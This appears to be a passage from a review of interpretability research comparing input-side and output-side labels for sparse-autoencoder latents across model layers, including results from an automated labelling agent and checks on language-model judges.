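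How the agent achieved this counts against the claim that late labels fail for lack of output evidence. When an input label fails, DAFI's standard repairs are to narrow it, add exclusions and write new test prompts, all of which use input evidence. If late labels needed output evidence to describe their inputs, these repairs shouldn't have worked so well. Many of the first labels at layer 24 seem to have been imprecise because nobody had tested them on near misses.

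On the output side, the initial gap is reversed, with scores of 0.230 at layer 0 and 0.468 at layer 24. After revision, the two layers differ by only 0.015. The gap narrows less in a comparison on 100 of the latents, where token-change labels scored 0.108 at layer 0 and 0.461 at layer 24, while DAFI's scored 0.637 and 0.733. The agent reduced that gap from 0.35 to 0.10, or by almost three quarters.

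Intervention scores may rise in late layers simply because those layers are closer to the output, which makes their effects easier to read. Paulo and colleagues think this is the likely reason. Closeness isn't sufficient, because even in late layers, latents in a dictionary of random directions had effects that their explainer couldn't describe. But DAFI's results suggest that closeness accounts for much of the difference between early and late latents, since an agent can describe the effects of early latents nearly as well if it looks for them in the right place.

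One reason is that DAFI turns a latent up in text where the latent is already active, while the token-change method uses random text. The output list can also be misleading in early layers. For example, the "primary" latent at layer 8 makes the model output "school", a clear effect that the output score from Arad and colleagues doesn't measure.

However, the near match between layers after revision partly results from the method. The agent works towards the same scores that Liu and colleagues report, and it stops once all three parts pass. An output label needs only 0.5 to pass, so its score tends to stop improving somewhere above that at every layer. The agent can also change the prompts, position and strength of the intervention when an output label fails. Some of the improvement may therefore come from finding an effect that is easier to describe, rather than describing the original one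 better.

The input tests have a different weakness. They check whether text that fits the label activates the latent, but not whether the label covers all the text that activates it. For example, a latent at layer 0 might fire on "salt", "referee" and "Tuesday". The label "the word salt" could get perfect coverage and boundary rejection, because related prompts about pepper or sugar would leave the latent inactive. With detection, the same label would miss two thirds of the active passages if the three words were equally common. This may be why layer 0 does best on the input tests, while the earliest layers of Gemma 2 9B had the lowest detection and fuzzing scores. The models and dictionaries also differ, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

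A smaller test on another model, Qwen3 1.7B, shows no steady trend in either direction. Liu and colleagues ran DAFI on 20 latents at each of five layers, without giving it any lessons from its earlier work on Gemma.

| Layer of Qwen3 1.7B | Coverage | Boundary rejection | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.446 |
| 7 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.176 |
| 14 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.518 |
| 21 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.371 |
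| 27 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.573 |

Coverage is highest at layer 27, the last of these layers, but it does not rise steadily with depth. It is lowest at layer 7, a quarter of the way up, and lower at layer 21 than at layers 0 and 14. When the agent could reuse what it had learned on Gemma, coverage rose from 0.90 to 0.95 at layer 27 but only from 0.54 to 0.57 at layer 7. The output score at layer 7 improved more, from 0.176 to 0.327.

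### Language models as judges

Language models judge many of these results, and the judge is often the same model that wrote the labels. GPT-4o mini did both for Gur-Arieh and colleagues, as did DeepSeek-V4-Pro for DAFI. A judge may favour labels that sound like its own. It could also create a false trend across layers if it recognised one kind of effect, such as a list of near-synonyms, more easily than others.

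Both teams checked their judges. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had three graduate students do the output test for 100 latents, and GPT-4o mini passed a statistical test for whether it could replace them. Six students also rated labels for 100 Gemma latents directly. They preferred ordinary labels on the input side, projection labels on the output side and combined labels on both, although projection labels led by less than they had in GPT-4o mini's judgments.

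For DAFI, a second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with DeepSeek on whether an output label passed in 87.1% of decisions. The two judges' output scores for a latent differed by 0.129 on average. Random differences of that size would mostly cancel out over 50 latents per layer, so they are unlikely to explain the initial gap of 0.238 between layers 0 and 24. But they make the order of the layers after revision less certain, because the five final averages are within 0.055 of each other. A consistent bias for or against one layer wouldn't cancel out, and Liu and colleagues report the agreement only for all layers together.

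Some of the evidence doesn't depend on a judge. Arad and colleagues calculated their scores from the model's own activations and probabilities, and found the same shift towards output in late layers. In DAFI's input tests, a language model writes the prompts, but the tests measure whether the latent is active on them.

It is less clear what a high output score means in practice. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Arad and colleagues found that keeping only latents with output scores of at least 0.1 raised a benchmark score for steering the model's text from 0.293 to 0.546. Liu and colleagues tried the same kind of filter on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and found no such gain. The two studies used different judges and chose the strength of the intervention differently, so their results don't show whether the smaller model's late latents have less useful effects.
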